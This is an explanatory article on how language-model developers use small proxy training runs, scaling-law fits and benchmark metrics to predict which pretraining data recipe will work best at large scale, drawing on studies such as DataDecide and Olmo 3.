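# Predicting the effects of pretraining data changes from small experiments

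## The decision and the small experiments that inform it

A large language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long first stage in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words. Its developers have to choose that text beforehand. They can rarely afford to pretrain the large model twice, so they usually train many much smaller models on the candidate texts, then train the large one on the texts that produced the best small models.

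Suppose a team has collected web pages, computer code, academic papers and encyclopedias, and has the budget for one large run. Before the run starts, the team must choose what share of the training text will come from each source, with the shares summing to one. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, compare the task to a recipe, in which more of one ingredient means less of the others, so nobody can judge an ingredient's effect on its own.

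*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, documents one such decision in full. The developers built a training set of 5.93 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from a pool of 9.31 trillion. Web pages made up 76.1% of the training set, academic PDFs 13.6%, code 6.89%, mathematical web pages 2.56%, papers from arXiv 0.86%, and Wikipedia with Wikibooks 0.04%. These proportions differ substantially from the pool's. Code was only about 1.5% of the pool, so raising its share to 6.89% meant using the code roughly three times.

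A *domain* is a group of texts that the team handles as one ingredient, and the *mixture* is the set of each domain's share of the training data. A *recipe* covers the sources, the shares, the filters and the removal of duplicates. The large run is the *target run*, which produces the *target model*. The small, cheap runs that stand in for it are *proxy runs*, which produce *proxy models*. According to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a data team at a frontier company typically does the proxy runs and recommends a recipe, and a separate training team then tunes the large run around it.

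### What a run costs and what it yields

The cost of a run depends mainly on two numbers: how many parameters the model has (the adjustable numbers inside it, N) and how many tokens it trains on (D). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out the estimate that the field still uses. To process one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. That gives 6N operations per token and

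C ≈ 6 × N × D

for the whole run. The estimate ignores some smaller costs, such as the part of the work that grows with the length of the passage the model reads at once.

The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations. The proxy models for its mixture had 30 million parameters and were trained on 3 billion tokens, which took about 5.4 × 10¹⁷ operations each. The target run took as much compute as nearly two million proxy runs. The team's rule of thumb was five proxy runs per domain. For 24 domains that is 120 runs, which together take less than 0.01% of the target run's compute. The gap is wider for larger models. Reflection AI's Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them on any one token (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Its pretraining on 23.8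 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, counting only the parameters used on each token.

The simplest result of a run is a loss. The team keeps some text out of training and checks what probability the finished model gives to each token that actually comes next in that text. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. If the model gives the right token a probability of one in eight, that token contributes ln 8 ≈ 2.08. A lower loss is better, and an average loss of 2.2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in nine.

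Loss falls with compute in a regular way. Kaplan and colleagues fitted it with a pure power law, though they noted that the curve must flatten somewhere before it reaches zero. Later work adds a floor:

L = E + A / C^a

Here E is the loss that remains no matter how much compute is used, because text is partly unpredictable. A sets how far a model's loss is above E at a given compute budget, and a sets how fast that gap shrinks as compute increases. Researchers can't observe E directly and instead estimate it by fitting the curve, which is why *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) calls it the "estimated irreducible loss". They also have some choice about which runs to include in the fit, since the same compute can train a big model on few tokens or a small one on many. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) keeps only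 the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute.

In an invented example, recipes P and Q both have a = 0.1. Recipe P has E = 1.80 and A = 100. Recipe Q has a lower floor, E = 1.70, but a larger A of 110.

| Compute (operations) | Loss with P | Loss with Q |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.385 | 3.443 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.800 | 2.800 |
| 10²² | 2.431 | 2.394 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.198 | 2.138 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by about 0.63, so the gains get smaller. For P, the loss falls by 0.585, then 0.369, then 0.233. The ranking of the two recipes also reverses, so a team that compared them at 10¹⁸ operations would choose P and have the worse model at 10²⁴.

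### Four questions for small runs

Teams use proxy runs to settle four different things, and the runs are much better suited to some of them than to others.

The simplest decision is which of several finished corpora to train on. A team trains the same small model on each corpus and compares the results to rank the corpora. Often only the top of the ranking matters.

Choosing the shares is harder because there are so many candidate mixtures. With four domains and steps of five percentage points, there are 1,771 possible mixtures. With 24 domains, there are about 960 billion. The team can test only a tiny fraction of them, so it has to fit a formula or regression to the proxy runs and look for the mixture with the best predicted result, which may be one it never tried. The loss changes slowly near a smooth optimum, so a small error in the chosen shares usually raises it only slightly.

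To filter a dataset, a team scores every document for quality with a small classifier and chooses a cut-off. A stricter cut-off leaves better text but less of it, and a small run can mislead the team about this trade-off because it is too short to repeat the data. The top tenth of a trillion-token pool is 100 billion tokens. A proxy run on 3 billion tokens would not use them all, but a target run on 5.5 trillion would have to pass over them 55 times.

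The last question is whether the target model, which is far larger than any of the proxies, will have a given ability, such as writing programs that work. Ranking the recipes does not answer this, since even the best may fall short. Small models often cannot even be used to rank them. *Olmo 3* notes that models trained with little compute score at chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Some abilities may also appear only once the model's size, or the share of relevant text, passes a threshold. In that case, chance-level proxy scores are equally consistent with the target model having the ability and lacking it.

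Small experiments can rank recipes more easily than they can predict each recipe's loss, because errors shared by the recipes cancel. In the table above, using the loss at 10¹⁸ operations to estimate the loss at 10²⁴ gives an error of more than 1.1 for either recipe, but the comparison would still be correct if both errors were the same size. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), explains that recipes keep their order at every scale if the mixture affects only the floor E in the loss formula. If the mixture also affects how fast the loss falls, or from what height, the curves can cross, as P and Q do. RegMix, a widely used method for choosing mixtures, relies on the assumption that the order holds, and Mao and Du point out that this is why its developers judged it mainly by how well it ranked mixtures across scales.

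Evidence suggests that the simple comparison is hard to beat. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models on 25 corpora and found that ranking the corpora with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted the better corpus at 1 billion parameters in about 80% of pairs. Eight ways of extrapolating a scaling law did no better for the same compute. Extrapolation could in principle predict a crossing that a comparison at one small scale would miss, but it has to estimate several constants per recipe from a few noisy points, and a small error in the constant *a* grows as the curve is extended to the target scale. Noise also limits plain ranking. When 1-billion-parameter runs were repeated with a different random start and data order, benchmark accuracy varied with a standard deviation as high as 2 percentage points for some recipes, so two recipes closer together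 than that can swap places by chance.

### Scoring the predictions

Researchers use three measures of how well small runs predict the results of large ones, and a small invented example is enough to compute all three. Suppose a team tries four data recipes, each weighted towards one source, and unusually has enough compute to train a model on every recipe at both small and large scale.

| Recipe | Proxy loss | Proxy rank | Target loss | Target rank |
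|---|---|---|---|---|
| More web | 3.42 | 1 | 2.31 | 2 |
| More code | 3.45 | 2 | 2.27 | 1 |
| More papers | 3.51 | 3 | 2.36 | 3 |
| More encyclopedias | 3.60 | 4 | 2.40 | 4 |

*Rank correlation* compares the two orderings as wholes. Spearman's version, the usual one here, is based on the difference between each recipe's two ranks. The squares of these differences add up to 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2, so with n = 4 recipes, the correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values near 0.

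Magnusson and colleagues use *decision accuracy*, the share of recipe pairs that the proxy runs rank correctly. Four recipes make six pairs. The proxy runs get the pair of web and code wrong and the other five right, so the decision accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing would give 50%, which is the baseline for judging a figure like 80%.

*Regret* is how much worse the chosen recipe does at target scale than the best available one. The web-heavy recipe ranks first in the proxy runs and reaches 2.31 at target scale. The best available recipe reaches 2.27, so the regret is 0.04.

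Regret can differ even when rank correlation and decision accuracy are the same. Suppose that web and code had kept their order at target scale and the bottom two had swapped instead. Rank correlation would still be 0.8 and decision accuracy still 83%, but regret would be zero because the team would have chosen the best recipe. Regret is what matters to someone about to pay for a single run. Rank correlation and decision accuracy use all the recipes, which makes them steadier when there are few to compare.

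Wang and colleagues use a more forgiving version of regret, in which the team takes the top k recipes from the proxy runs, trains all of them at target scale and keeps the best. In the table, k = 2 reduces the regret to zero but requires a second large run. In their own experiments with 23 recipes, though, the regret could exceed 0.25 when the proxy runs used a conventional learning rate (the size of the adjustment at each training step) and k was small. By comparison, recipe P in the earlier table improves by slightly less than 0.25 when training goes from 10²² to 10²⁴ operations.

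### From hand-set shares to swarms

For a long time people set the shares by judgement, as the builders of the Pile, a public dataset with 22 domains, did for its default weights. For GLaM and PaLM, Google's developers tuned the weights on the tasks they wanted the models to do well, which can take thousands of training runs, according to Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) in *DoReMi*. Their own method used two small training runs. They first trained a 280-million-parameter reference model on the default shares. Then they trained a second model of the same size, continually shifting weight towards the domains where its loss exceeded the reference model's by the most. High loss alone may only mean that the text is unpredictable, but if a similar model has reached a lower loss, there is more to learn. They used the average of the weights over the second run as the mixture for a model with 8 billion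 parameters.

Web text from Common Crawl went from 11% of the Pile mixture to 61%, and Wikipedia fell from 9% to 7%. The large model's loss improved in all 22 domains, including those whose share had fallen. It scored 6.5 percentage points higher on average across five question-answering and text-completion tasks than a model trained on the default shares, and reached that model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. The two small runs took 8% of the large run's compute. However, a 1-billion-parameter proxy produced quite different shares, which helped the 8-billion-parameter model less. Xie and colleagues suspected that their optimizer was the cause, and left open how well such shares transfer between model sizes.

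Most later methods no longer adjust the shares during a run. They train a *swarm*, a set of proxy runs that each use one fixed mixture. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheme behind Olmo 3 in three steps: train the swarm, fit a regression that predicts performance from the shares, and search for the mixture with the best prediction. RegMix had used 512 models of 1 million parameters for 17 domains. By late 2026, *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) was using 512 to 1,024 models of 30 to 100 million parameters, for as many as 288 domains. The largest target model used to test its mixtures had 4 billion parameters and was trained on 80 billion tokens. By the 6ND estimate, that training took about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/1,700 of the compute used to pretrain Beam.

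## Comparing whole corpora with small models

A team choosing between finished corpora trains a small model on each and picks the corpus whose model scores best on a set of benchmarks. Everything else stays the same, including the model's size and design and the number of training tokens, so any difference in scores comes from the data or from chance. The development of DCLM, a public corpus of filtered web pages, relied heavily on such comparisons.

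The method works only if the corpora rank in the same order when the models are larger, and for years hardly anyone could check this. A team would train one large model on the corpus it had chosen and never find out how the rejected corpora would have done. Good results from that model were weak evidence for the choice, since another corpus might have produced a better model. Magnusson and colleagues built DataDecide to make the comparison possible by training the larger model on every candidate corpus too.

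### The DataDecide suite

The suite covers 25 corpora, most of them in a few families. Five are versions of Dolma 1.7, a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens from many sources. One is the whole corpus, and the other four respectively omit code, both code and mathematics, Reddit posts, and Flan (a collection of instructions with answers). Seven come from DCLM's main corpus, either whole or cut down by a stricter quality filter. Five combine the Falcon web corpus with Dolma's web pages and differ in how they are filtered, and three blend Dolma with DCLM in different proportions. The remaining five are an older Dolma release with extra sources, Falcon on its own, the web corpus C4, and two refined versions of the FineWeb corpus, FineWeb-Edu and FineWeb-Pro.

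On each corpus, the researchers trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each size three times with different random seeds, which set the model's starting values and the order of the data, for a total of 1,050 models (25 corpora × 14 sizes × 3 seeds). Every model was trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, five times the ratio usually considered most efficient for training compute. Developers often train this long because it lets them use a smaller model, which takes less compute to run. The researchers set the learning rate and batch size with a formula based on model size, a choice that can itself affect the rankings.

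The table gives the compute for some of the sizes, using the 6ND estimate and the exact parameter counts behind the rounded names.

| Model | Training tokens | Compute (operations) | Share of one 1B run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 0.4 billion | 8.9 × 10¹⁵ | 0.001% |
| 20M | 1.9 billion | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.03% |
| 90M | 9.8 billion | 5.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.8% |
| 150M | 15 billion | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.9% |
| 300M | 30 billion | 5.8 × 10¹⁹ | 8% |
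| 530M | 53 billion | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 24% |
| 1B | 100 billion | 7.1 × 10²⁰ | 100% |

Comparing all 25 corpora with 150M models takes about half the compute of a single 1B run, while comparing them at 1B would take 25 such runs. The whole suite, including repeated runs, used about 820,000 Nvidia H100 GPU hours.

The researchers tested every model on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. These cover school science (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA), academic and professional subjects (MMLU), common sense (HellaSwag, PIQA, CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA and WinoGrande) and yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). Small models are poor at answering with a letter, so the researchers computed the probability that a model assigns to the text of each possible answer. They counted a question as correct if the right answer had the highest probability, after adjusting for length on some benchmarks.

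The better of two corpora is the one whose 1B models have the higher average score across the three seeds. Averaging makes it less likely that one lucky run determines the result. For the smaller sizes, the researchers stopped the second and third runs early, since a team relying on proxies would not want to use much compute on repeats.

### How often the small models were right

The 25 corpora form 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 pairs, so the 150M models' 80% accuracy means about 240 correct predictions and 60 wrong ones.

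Each tenfold increase in compute improved decision accuracy by roughly the same amount. A partly trained larger model predicted the winning corpora about as well as a smaller model trained to completion with the same compute. A team can therefore train larger proxies and get a provisional ranking before training finishes.

The average hides large differences between benchmarks. Predictions for ARC Easy were consistently useful with a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. MMLU and ARC Challenge also took relatively little compute to predict. For HellaSwag, SocialIQA and WinoGrande, prediction accuracy improved with extra compute only above a certain threshold. For BoolQ, proxies of every size below the target did little better than guessing, and only partly trained 1B models gave useful predictions.

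Magnusson and colleagues trace much of this to noise, the variation in a benchmark score when the same recipe is rerun with a different seed, and spread, the variation between the average scores of different recipes. A benchmark can separate two corpora only if the gap between their scores is larger than the combined noise of their runs. MMLU did well because its noise was low, and ARC Easy because its scores were widely spread.

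Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, suggest another reason for BoolQ's poor showing. They used a method developed for testing people, which estimates each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. BoolQ's questions were nearly all equally hard, and their difficulty varied less than half as much as that of ARC Challenge's questions. The questions also differed little in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones, so each extra question added little information about which of two models was better.

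Some of the weakness at small sizes comes from scoring answers only as right or wrong. Magnusson and colleagues instead scored the probability of the correct answer, and got above 80% on several benchmarks with 0.01% of the target compute. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, have since passed 85% for the ten-benchmark average with about a tenth of that compute.

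### Why fitted curves did no better

Ranking corpora with proxy models of a single size misses cases where one corpus overtakes another between that size and the target model's. This is the main reason to fit curves to results from several sizes instead. Meta's Llama 3 developers, among others, have used such curves to predict benchmark results.

Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of doing it. Their standard version has two steps. They fit the loss on the benchmark's correct answers as a function of compute, using the formula L = E + A / C^a from the previous section. Then they turn the predicted loss into a predicted accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

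accuracy = b + h / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the accuracy of a model with a very high loss, b + h is the accuracy that models approach as the loss falls, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and k sets how steep the change is. That makes seven constants to estimate for each corpus on each benchmark. Other versions dropped the floor E, treated parameters and tokens as separate inputs, predicted accuracy directly from compute, left out early checkpoints, or added an artificial data point with zero loss and perfect accuracy.

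They also varied which model sizes went into the fit, either starting with the three smallest and adding larger ones, or leaving out the smallest as too noisy. At best, the eight methods did as well as ranking the corpora at a single model size with the same compute.

When the researchers fitted all the sizes below 1B, the best version missed the actual 1B accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on average, and the standard version by 3.1. The version with separate terms for parameters and tokens missed by 65 points. It was at a particular disadvantage because parameters and tokens rose together in every run, so the researchers could not separate their effects. An error of about 3 points is considerable when the average scores of the best and worst corpora in the suite differ by only 7.6 points.

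Compute is part of the explanation. A fit requires training models of at least three sizes. With the same total compute, plain ranking can use a single larger model whose results are closer to the target's.

The fit also magnifies errors in the measurements. Recipe P from the earlier invented example has E = 1.80, A = 100 and a = 0.1, so its true losses at 10¹⁶, 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations are 4.312, 3.795 and 3.385. A curve through these three points recovers the formula exactly and correctly predicts a loss of 2.800 at 10²⁰. If a lucky seed made the loss at 10¹⁸ 0.010 too low, at 3.375, the curve through the three points would be less bent. It would predict 2.755 at 10²⁰ and 2.344 at 10²², where the true value is 2.431.

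An error of 0.010 in one run grows to 0.045 two orders of magnitude further on and 0.087 after four, and it lowers the estimated floor from 1.80 to 1.54. Simply ranking the corpora at 10¹⁸ would have kept the error at 0.010. The further the target is from the proxies, the more the comparison depends on the estimated floors, which are the least certain part of the fit.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They show that even models with 4 million parameters follow regular scaling curves, provided researchers search hard enough for good training settings. They could not fit the curve reliably when they tried 16 settings at each size, and the fit was accurate only when they tried 256. They still advise against relying on extrapolated losses, because small errors compound. Their experiments compare model designs on fixed data, and they expect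 research on data to need different techniques.

When a fit uses the loss on general text instead of on the benchmark, the choice of text can also change which corpus looks better. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) compared models pretrained on C4 with models pretrained on another corpus, RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, RedPajama seemed better when the researchers measured loss on C4 text, and C4 seemed better when they measured it on code. DataDecide avoids this problem by using the loss on the benchmark's own answers.

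These results don't show that crossings are rare enough to ignore. The 80% accuracy limits how many there can be between 150M and 1B, because plain ranking gets every true crossing wrong. But Magnusson and colleagues often saw the fitted trends cross, and had trouble telling real crossings from evaluation noise. A method that could tell them apart would be more accurate than plain ranking.

Several newer methods extrapolate better than the eight in DataDecide. Truong and colleagues replaced the two-step fit with an estimate of each model's underlying ability, which rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. They calibrated the questions on five of the DataDecide corpora and predicted the order of the other 20, using only 50 questions per benchmark. Their method beat the older fits on four benchmarks and matched the best of them on MMLU and both versions of ARC, but it found no usable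 trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag or WinoGrande. They compared it only with other scaling laws, so it is unclear whether it beats ranking the corpora by their results at one model size.

Other researchers have trained a model to do the extrapolation. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to predict the rest of a training run from its early part. The network identified the better of two runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for a fitted S-curve, though the runs differed in their training settings, not their data. *Meta Models* (2026) applied a general-purpose predictor for tabular data to the DataDecide runs. Using the records of smaller models, it predicted the average accuracy of the 750M and 1B models with an average error of 1.62 points. The older fits had much larger errors, but they had to predict each benchmark separately, so the figures are not directly comparable.

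The case for curves is stronger when a team can make good measurements at many model sizes. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) argues that comparing whole curves is less likely to lead to wrong conclusions than comparing a few points, especially points at small scales. In its experiments on models that link images with text, neither of two datasets scaled better on every task. DataDecide's narrower result is that one well-chosen size works as well as a fitted curve when compute for the proxies is scarce.

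### What 80% is worth

For a team that will train only one large model, regret matters more than decision accuracy, which can be a poor guide to it. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) examines how much such a team could lose by trusting decision accuracy. The title refers to John Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts, which were 96.6% correct, although forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% correct.

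Suppose the proxies rank the 25 corpora perfectly, except that they put the worst one first. Only the 24 pairs that include the worst corpus are then in the wrong order, out of 300, so decision accuracy is 276/300, or 92%. Yet the team would choose the worst corpus, which scores 7.6 points below the best.

Proxies can also misrank many pairs of corpora without causing any regret. If they rank the top 14 corpora perfectly and reverse the order of the bottom 11, they get 11 × 10 / 2 = 55 pairs wrong. Decision accuracy falls to 82%, but regret is zero because the team still picks the best corpus.

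Viola applied this reasoning to the DataDecide results, treating each of the 13 smaller model sizes as a separate way of choosing a corpus. For each size, he computed the largest regret that any ranking with the same decision accuracy could produce, given the actual 1B scores. This worst-case regret was the full 7.6 points for every size, because no size had a decision accuracy above 89%, and even a ranking with 92% accuracy can put the worst corpus first.

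This is a worst case, and it doesn't show how likely a large loss is. The calculation allows for every possible set of proxy scores, including ones that no real training run would produce. A proxy that orders 24 corpora perfectly but puts the worst one on top would be very strange. Ordinary noise mostly swaps corpora that are close together, which causes only small losses. Viola lists this pessimism among the limitations of the method.

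A rough calculation gives a more typical figure. If the corpora's proxy and target scores followed a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the proxies would put a share 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of pairs in the right order, so an accuracy of 80% would correspond to r ≈ 0.81. At target scale, the best of 25 corpora would on average score 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, and the one the proxies ranked first would score 0.81 × 1.97 ≈ 1.59 above the mean. The expected regret is therefore about 0.38 standard deviations. A gap of 7.6 points between the best and worst of 25 corpora implies a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the team would lose about 0.7 points on average.

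The actual losses in the audit were often larger than that. The corpus that the proxies ranked first came within one point of the best for only 4 of the 13 sizes, probably partly because 9 of those sizes are smaller than 150M, where decision accuracy is lower. The result also depends on which corpora are near the top, and with a single set of 25 corpora, a few near-ties can change the count.

One point is a strict standard because the 1B scores are themselves noisy. The standard deviation on a single benchmark is as high as 2 points for some recipes. Averaging three runs reduces that to about 1.2 points, and averaging ten benchmarks should reduce it further, but Viola treated the 1B averages as exact. The released benchmark results for the 750M proxy models stop at about 41% of their planned training, and those for the 530M models at 89%, so these two sizes look somewhat worse as guides than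 they might if fully trained.

Viola also considered choosing the best corpus separately for each benchmark, as a team might if it wanted several specialised models. Across all corpora and benchmarks, the 530M models' scores had a correlation of 0.977 with those of the 1B models. But this correlation also doesn't rule out choosing the worst corpus for every benchmark, which would lower scores by 12.1 points on average compared with the best choices. Some benchmarks are easier than others for every model, and that alone can produce a high correlation, even if the proxies cannot distinguish between the corpora.

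Weighting each mistake by its size gives a tighter guarantee. When Viola used a statistic based on the actual score gaps between misordered corpora, the maximum possible loss per benchmark from choosing a corpus with the 530M models fell to about 5 points. He recommends that researchers publish full tables of proxy and target scores so that anyone can calculate the regret for their own decision.

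### How far the results carry

DataDecide's target models are small by current standards. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 1,500 times as much compute as a 1B run. The 80% figure is for a jump from 150M to 1B, roughly a 50-fold increase in compute. The longest jump in the suite, from 4M to 1B, is about 80,000-fold, and plain benchmark scores are much less reliable over that distance. For Olmo 3, the target took nearly two million times as much compute as the proxy.

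All the runs also use the same ratio of tokens to parameters, and the benchmarks are multiple-choice questions that suit small models. The 80% figure may not hold for models built to write software or solve long mathematical problems.

The choice of corpora may matter just as much. All but three of the 25 are versions or blends of Dolma, DCLM and Falcon, and many share much of their text. This overlap could make the test harder, because models trained on nearly identical corpora get similar scores, and noise can easily reverse their order. It could also make the test easier, because models trained on similar web pages probably improve at similar rates as they grow, so fewer pairs of corpora would truly change order between small and large models.

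In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) compared nine corpora that different groups had built independently. They trained models of 0.13, 0.4, 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from each corpus and averaged the scores on 11 benchmarks. The order of the conventional web corpora was broadly stable across model sizes. Nemotron-CC-HQ and DCLM led, followed by FineWeb-Edu and HPLT-2.0, then SlimPajama and the Pile. The gaps widened as the models grew, so the differences measured with small models were understated but mostly in the right direction.

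MixtureVitae was the exception. It consists mostly of permissively licensed text and contains much more mathematics, code, reasoning and instruction data than a typical web corpus. It ranked near the bottom at 0.13 billion parameters but had caught up with HPLT-2.0 and FineWeb-Edu at 1.7 billion, so a team that had compared the corpora only at the smallest size would have discarded it.

MixtureVitae caught up with FineWeb-Edu almost entirely through two benchmarks. Its 1.7B model scored 0.39 on MMLU against 0.26 for FineWeb-Edu's, and 0.49 against 0.21 on CommonsenseQA. Random guessing would give about 0.25 on MMLU, which has four options per question, and 0.20 on CommonsenseQA, which has five, so the FineWeb-Edu model was barely above chance on both. Across the other nine benchmarks, FineWeb-Edu still led by 0.64 to 0.59. The ranking therefore changed because only MixtureVitae's model had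 learned to handle certain kinds of question, and a proxy model too small to learn this would not have shown the difference.

Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that teams should compare corpora at several model sizes. Even without fitting a curve, a team can see whether a candidate corpus rises in the ranking as the models get larger. This matters most for a corpus whose contents differ sharply from the rest, since the evidence for stable rankings comes mainly from web text. They also warn that if the smallest model in a series was badly trained, its low score makes the later improvement look faster than it is, and the corpus may get credit for a trend caused by poor training settings.

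## Choosing what to measure

Accuracy is often a poor measure for a small model, even when the goal is a large model that answers questions correctly. Two models that guess at random on 500 questions with four options each will typically differ by about 2 points by chance, which is more than the real gap between many pairs of corpora. Accuracy also changes only when the model's first choice changes, so a model can learn a lot about a question without its score improving.

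An example question asks which metal is liquid at room temperature and offers mercury, lithium, calcium and uranium. The table gives made-up probabilities that three models of increasing size might assign to each word, followed by several ways of scoring the result.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury (correct) | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Lithium | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Calcium | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
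| Uranium | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Margin | −0.20 | −0.06 | 0.04 |
| Normalised probability | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Total probability | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Bits per byte | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

The probability of mercury rises from 0.10 in the small model to 0.24 in the medium one, but both models score 0 because they still give lithium a higher probability. It rises by only another 0.08 in the large model, and the score goes from 0 to 1. Averaging over many questions smooths out some of these steps, but progress on questions that the model still gets wrong adds nothing to the average.

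### Scoring the probability of the answer

Magnusson and colleagues tested four alternatives to accuracy on the DataDecide models. The simplest is the *probability of the correct answer*. The *margin* is that probability minus the probability of the likeliest wrong answer. The *total probability* is the sum of the probabilities of all the options, and the *normalised probability* is the correct answer's share of that total. The researchers adjusted each answer's probability for its length, since a longer text is less probable, and averaged each measure over all the questions.

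They then checked how well each score from the small models predicted which corpus would give the higher accuracy at 1 billion parameters. On five of the ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the probability of the correct answer and the total probability worked better than accuracy at small sizes. On the other five, all the measures did about equally well. With 0.01% of the target compute, which is enough to train a model of about 10 million parameters on each corpus, the probability of the correct answer gave over 80% decision accuracy on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests, MBPP and HumanEval.

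Programming tests gained the most from measuring the probability of a correct answer instead of accuracy. Small models write almost no working programs, so ranking corpora by accuracy was little better than guessing, but the models still differ in the probability they give to a correct program. On two mathematics benchmarks, small-model results correctly predicted over 80% of the time which corpus would make correct solutions more probable at 1 billion parameters, but they did not predict which would lead to more solved problems. One likely reason is that 1-billion-parameter models solve so few of these problems that ranking corpora by the number solved is mostly noise.

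The two simplest probability scores lose their advantage as the proxies grow. Their decision accuracy stays roughly flat or falls, while the decision accuracy of the other metrics (accuracy, margin and normalised probability) keeps rising and tends to overtake it once the proxies use at least a tenth of the target compute. Accuracy depends on how the right answer compares with the wrong ones, which the probability of the right answer alone doesn't measure. A corpus with many pages about metals could make all four words more likely without helping the model choose between them. For very small models, that increase may still be useful evidence that the corpus covers the subject.

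Plain likelihood predicts better than accuracy on some benchmarks and worse on others. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) used 1-billion-parameter models to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning. Averaged over four benchmarks, the small models' accuracy explained 33% of the variation in the larger model's scores, and their plain likelihood explained 41%. Likelihood was a much better predictor on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (87% against 36%), and a much worse one on CommonsenseQA (7% against 68%). The average rose to 85% when the researchers scored the small models on solutions written by a much stronger model and gave more weight to the tokens that the stronger model gave a higher probability.

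Patel and colleagues ranked the DataDecide corpora with a score that also relies on worked solutions. It counts how often the next token of the solution is among the small model's five most likely tokens, with more weight on common tokens. A model may often rank the correct token in its top five even if it could never produce the whole solution. However, they tried 80 measures and picked the best after seeing the results, and the best one differed from task to task. A team that has to choose a measure in advance should therefore expect to do somewhat worse.

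The way a benchmark presents and scores its questions can change how it ranks corpora. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 models with 2 billion parameters that differed only in their training data. Six Norwegian models took two versions of a test. One version scored the full text of each answer for accuracy, and the other scored the probability of the letter that labelled the right answer. The versions also adjusted and averaged the scores differently. They ranked 12 of the 15 pairs of corpora in opposite orders, and the corpus that came first on one version came last on the other.

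To choose between such tests, Qian and colleagues looked for scores that rise during training, are clearly above chance and rank the models consistently from one checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model) to the next. They compared setups that were identical except for the metric. The probability of the answer did better in 93% of these comparisons and accuracy in 6%. For three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, accuracy did better in 37%, which fits the DataDecide finding that it becomes more useful with scale. These criteria identify steady scores, but a steady score could still favour the wrong corpus, and Qian and colleagues did not train larger models on the same corpora to check.

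### Signal and noise

A benchmark must separate corpora by more than chance variation. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measures this by dividing a benchmark's *signal* by its *noise*. The signal is the gap between the best and worst models in a group, divided by the group's average score. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by the average of those scores. Suppose models trained on different corpora score between 37% and 43%, with an average of 40%, and a typical model's last checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The signal is then 6/40 = 0.15, the noise is 0.6/40 = 0.015, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 10.

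Measuring noise across a run's checkpoints requires no extra training. A test of this method used 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, ten with different starting values and ten with different data orders. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise was closely related to the variation from both sources (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). Checkpoint noise can also be large compared with the gaps between corpora. On ARC Challenge, scores varied over a range of 1.7 points in the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter run.

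On the DataDecide models, the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, which measures how well a benchmark predicted the better corpus. The ratio accounts for about 63% of the variance in decision accuracy between benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise alone was closely related to it. A team can calculate the ratio from the small models it has already trained, before it trains the large one.

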